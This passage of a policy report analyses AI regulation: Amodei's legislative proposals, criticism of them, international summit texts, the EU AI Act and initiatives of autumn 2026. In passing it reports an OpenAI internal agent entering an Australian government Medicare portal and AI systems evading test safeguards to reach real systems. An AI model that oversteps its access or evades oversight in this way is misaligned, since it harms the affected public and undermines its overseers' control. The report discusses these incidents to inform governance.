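The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be only $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it much more. Such an order might do what SB 53 did not, but it would apply only to OpenAI and would follow a lawsuit that could take years.

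### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in June that Trump's executive order should make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published a fuller outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants instead:

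1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help build its successors, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
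5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first principle is the most relevant to the Medicare breach because it covers models that a company uses internally. It would help only if lawmakers defined "serious" more broadly than California did. Amodei suggests sharing sensitive details with evaluators or regulators, but does not appear to propose a duty to tell foreign governments. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have pressed it to write to Australia sooner, but they could not have reported the breach before anyone noticed it.

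The second principle is the biggest change because it would let officials stop a model before it did any harm. It also carries the most obvious danger of abuse, since a government could block the models of a company it disliked. Anthropic is in court because it believes the Pentagon punished it for its opinions. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

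Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model do research on improving future models, while Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei warns that such steps cannot replace legislation, because a single company that did not take them could still endanger everyone.

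### Regulatory capture and the American lead

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb but a firm that makes many small custom models for business customers would have to pay repeatedly (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September Sacks had gone further, portraying the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

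The point about costs is sound, but lawmakers can mostly address it by exempting small firms. California and New York apply their full requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so neither the state laws nor his proposals should burden a firm that adapts a small model for a hospital or a bank. A new company that wanted to train its own frontier model would have more reason to complain. Exemptions also leave some risks unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which users can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

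Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company down is easiest on the one in front. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. These concerns are a reason for Congress to write the rules without leaving the details to Anthropic, rather than to go without rules.

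The other main objection is that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated AI companies. Under the proposed waiting period, a developer that trained two much stronger models a year could not use its best model for AI research for four to six months of that year, though it could still sell that model and do the research with older ones. If Chinese developers faced no such wait, they could close some of the gap. In response, Amodei proposes slowing them down too, through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection against the theft or copying of American models.

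This answer depends on controls that the United States must enforce well for years. If China got around them, the delay would fall on American companies but not Chinese ones. The answer is also hard to reconcile with cooperation, since Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while denying it chips. But the objection assumes that the present rules help the American lead. A serious accident could lead to much harsher restrictions, as Flournoy feared a battlefield failure would.

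Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals, although OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had found little urgency in Washington in September. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Federal law is therefore unlikely to catch up with the states soon.

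### How other governments responded

The best evidence that the failures prompted other countries to act comes from Australia. After the Medicare breach, its government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It also plans AI safety legislation in 2027. Ministers may have wanted that law anyway, since Information Age describes the breach as giving the government "more fuel" for it.

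There is much less evidence that the United States lost influence. Albanese's reported complaints were about OpenAI, not American policy, and no foreign government is on record as rejecting an American proposal because of either incident. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only the facts of the California lawsuit and did not use it to criticise American regulation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in late November for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but VandeHei and Allen do not connect his call with either break-in.

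Governments can lose confidence without announcing it, particularly allies that depend on American protection. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts in Australia said it needed better control of, and access to, its own AI, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. If ministers took that advice, they might buy fewer American models or test them more strictly. Such decisions would be better evidence of lost confidence than speeches, but it is too early to expect them.

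The breach also exposed a weakness in how Washington deals with its allies. In the same month that Washington agreed to an incident channel with China, Australia, a treaty ally, learned from an email to a public inbox that an American company's agent had entered a government system. Even Australian officials who trusted the United States could conclude that Australia should have its own rules.

American states may still influence what those rules contain. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. For example, Australia could borrow SB 53's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks, and add a deadline, which SB 53 lacks, for companies to tell the Australian government when their AI enters a government system.

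## International agreements on civilian AI safety

Since 2023 governments have held a series of summits on the risks of frontier AI, but nothing they agreed would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Britain convened the first summit and the Trump administration still signs some texts, so people who say the United States has gone from convening this work to abstaining from it overstate the change.

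| Text | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Widen access to AI through voluntary schemes |
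| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Evaluate models in common and share warnings |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They warned that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep working together, but set no rules for developers.

A smaller group made a more practical plan the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models. The United States took part, but China did not. Most of the companies were American, so the plan would have had little effect without them. The United States and the UK each set up an AI safety institute to do the testing, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

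At the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea got sixteen companies to make further voluntary safety commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set limits on the most severe ones, and not develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

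Ministers from 27 countries promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold might specify how much a model can help someone build a biological weapon before its developer must add safeguards or stop. The law firm Freshfields says the governments aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025.

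The companies did more to keep their promises than the governments did. They had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did, but each company chose its own thresholds. The governments never produced the shared thresholds they had promised, and TVC News wrote that the Paris summit "went the other way".

### The network of institutes

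In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. American, British and Singaporean testers had already tried out a joint test on one of Meta's Llama models to see how much small differences in method changed the results. One government cannot rely on another's test until it knows how much those differences matter.

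The network survived the change of administration but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

### Refusing in Paris, signing in New Delhi

In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, which 60 countries and organisations had endorsed, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). They had nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text was too vague on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech to turn attention from AI safety to AI's opportunities and warned against excessive regulation.

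The statement contained no strong safety rules, so refusing to sign it did not mean rejecting any. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada commends the earlier summits and only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The refusal mattered more as a sign of how the new administration saw such meetings.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, turned that view into policy. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Under the third, officials are to sell allies complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also had the American testing institute continue its work on the national security risks of frontier models. So the administration still wanted to lead, mainly by having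 other countries build on American technology.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, presented this offer at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also announced new financing to help poorer countries buy American systems, a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help install them, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

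The United States then signed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds this noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, but the text is easy to sign. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries among its endorsers, including China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". It includes a promise to respect national sovereignty, and mostly "takes note" of projects such as a shared library of testing tools.

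Companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). These commitments had little to do with severe risks. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

### The two binding texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration, Britain, the EU and Israel signed it on the first day. A country must ratify the convention before it is obliged to apply it, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to come into force.

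Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, parties can either apply the convention's principles or address the risks in some other way. American negotiators had pressed for this flexibility.

Article 3 contains two exclusions. A country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law and its democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but the convention contains no rules for its army.

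The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more detailed. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

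Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. The Act's introductory text explains that the exemption doesn't cover a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and that a military system loses the exemption if someone later uses it for policing or humanitarian work.

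### One model with several users

Suppose four European public bodies build tools on the same American model. The rules for each tool depend on what it is for.

| Use | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A public hospital summarises patient records | Applies | Applies |
| Police search for a suspect | Applies | Applies |
| An intelligence agency sorts intercepted messages | Excluded | The state may choose not to apply it |
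| An army ranks possible targets | Excluded | Excluded |

The developer still has duties under the AI Act because it sells the underlying model to civilians. But the tests the Act requires cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so they would not reveal how often the army's tool mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. A developer that trained a version only for armed forces could probably avoid the Act's tests for that version.

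The law of war applies to the army's attacks, but the international texts specifically on military AI are voluntary, and Directive 3000.09 would not cover the ranking tool even if the army were American. The army's tool is therefore subject to fewer binding AI rules than the hospital's, although its mistakes are more likely to kill people.

The EU AI Act exempts military AI for legal and political reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and few governments would let a civilian regulator inspect their targeting software. An army could still follow the Act's rules voluntarily. For instance, it could ask a developer for the test results the developer has already given the EU's AI Office, and add its own tests for targeting.

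### The UN bodies and China's rival offer

The UN also separates civilian from military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to review the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states to discuss it. Both deal only with non-military uses, so the panel cannot review how a civilian model is used by armed forces. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

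When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A few days later in New Delhi, Kratsios complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anyone. The panel is supposed to inform governments without prescribing policy, so the United States must be objecting to what such work might lead to.

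Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan. Li warned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience with the Global South. China wanted the organisation's headquarters in Shanghai, but said the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance.

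The United States and China are competing for influence in many of the same countries. Kratsios offers these countries American systems, loans and volunteers, and tells them that governance should be local. China offers them technology and a seat in an organisation. China's offer may appeal to governments that fear having no say over AI, but China would have difficulty convincing a rival that a body it founds and hosts is neutral, just as the United States would with norms it sponsors. Neither country's offer requires it to open its own most advanced models to inspection.

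### The initiatives of autumn 2026

In September, a group of mostly Western leaders began to organise without the United States. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, by text message, and Carney accepted within ten minutes. Leaders and their aides told the reporters that the United States seemed reluctant to address the risks of AI.

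Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission supported *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reached agreed levels of capability. The signatories cited AI systems that had recently evaded test safeguards and gained access to real systems. Anthony Albanese signed only days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The breach was probably not his only reason for signing, but it is the clearest link between an American company's failure and support for rules that the United States did not write.

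France gathered some of the same governments on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text stayed open for more endorsements, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

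Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which would cover an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Governments and companies agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share warnings of serious incidents. The Paris Call also recognises that harm can cross borders and that the law should make clear who is responsible.

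But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. The Paris Call also does not renew the governments' promise, made in Seoul two and a half years earlier, to set shared thresholds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

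Two weeks later, at a special summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to create a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be open about near misses as well as serious incidents. Participants were more immediately concerned about access and proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that cannot afford their own, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

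Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asks that humans be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check their work, and that AI serve the public without reaching people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

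The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so a safety compact there would reach the states that the Paris Call missed. But because the G20 normally works by consensus, any of them could weaken the text, as happened with autonomous weapons in Geneva. The group has acted without a member before, when the 2025 Johannesburg summit adopted a declaration despite a boycott by the United States. A safety compact without the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, would be worth much less unless those developers chose to follow it.

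### Whose rules American companies follow

One view is that the state hosting the leading AI companies shapes norms. That state controls the companies' export licences and government contracts, and its police and courts have jurisdiction over their offices. Another view is that norms are shaped by whoever writes binding rules for a large market. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so meeting the strictest standard everywhere may be cheaper than making a separate model for each country.

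American companies' choices help distinguish the two accounts because the US government has changed its position. It supported the Seoul process in 2024, but in 2025 the Trump administration attacked European technology rules just as the European Commission was asking developers to sign a code of practice on complying with the AI Act.

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
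|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Did not sign |

Companies do not simply follow their government, or few of them would have signed the European code. Five of the seven signed all of it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Only three signed the Paris Call, which is less demanding but has no law behind it. More companies probably signed the code because it gives them an easier way to show that they obey the AI Act, while the Paris Call offers little except a better reputation. Meta, which did not sign the code, still has to obey the Act.

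This favours the second account, but signing an agreement does not guarantee compliance. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, and two years later it ran an internal agent without the usual safeguards. The AI Act might not have prevented that either. It applies to models that developers put on the European market, so it probably does not cover an experimental model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. Only American authorities could send inspectors there without the company's consent.

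The host state can also pressure the states that write the rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. European companies had also been asking for a delay, so American pressure may not have been decisive, but the Commission clearly has to consider what the US government will tolerate. Foreign rules also do not protect a developer from its own government, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon excluded it from defence work.

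Both accounts leave out the companies' part in writing the norms. Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI published a similar policy around the new year, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Under the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies agreed to do much the same. The European code and California's SB 53 then made such frameworks part of legal compliance. An American practice did spread abroad and gain legal force, much as Lewis would have hoped, but companies started it, and foreign governments did more than Washington to make it an international norm.
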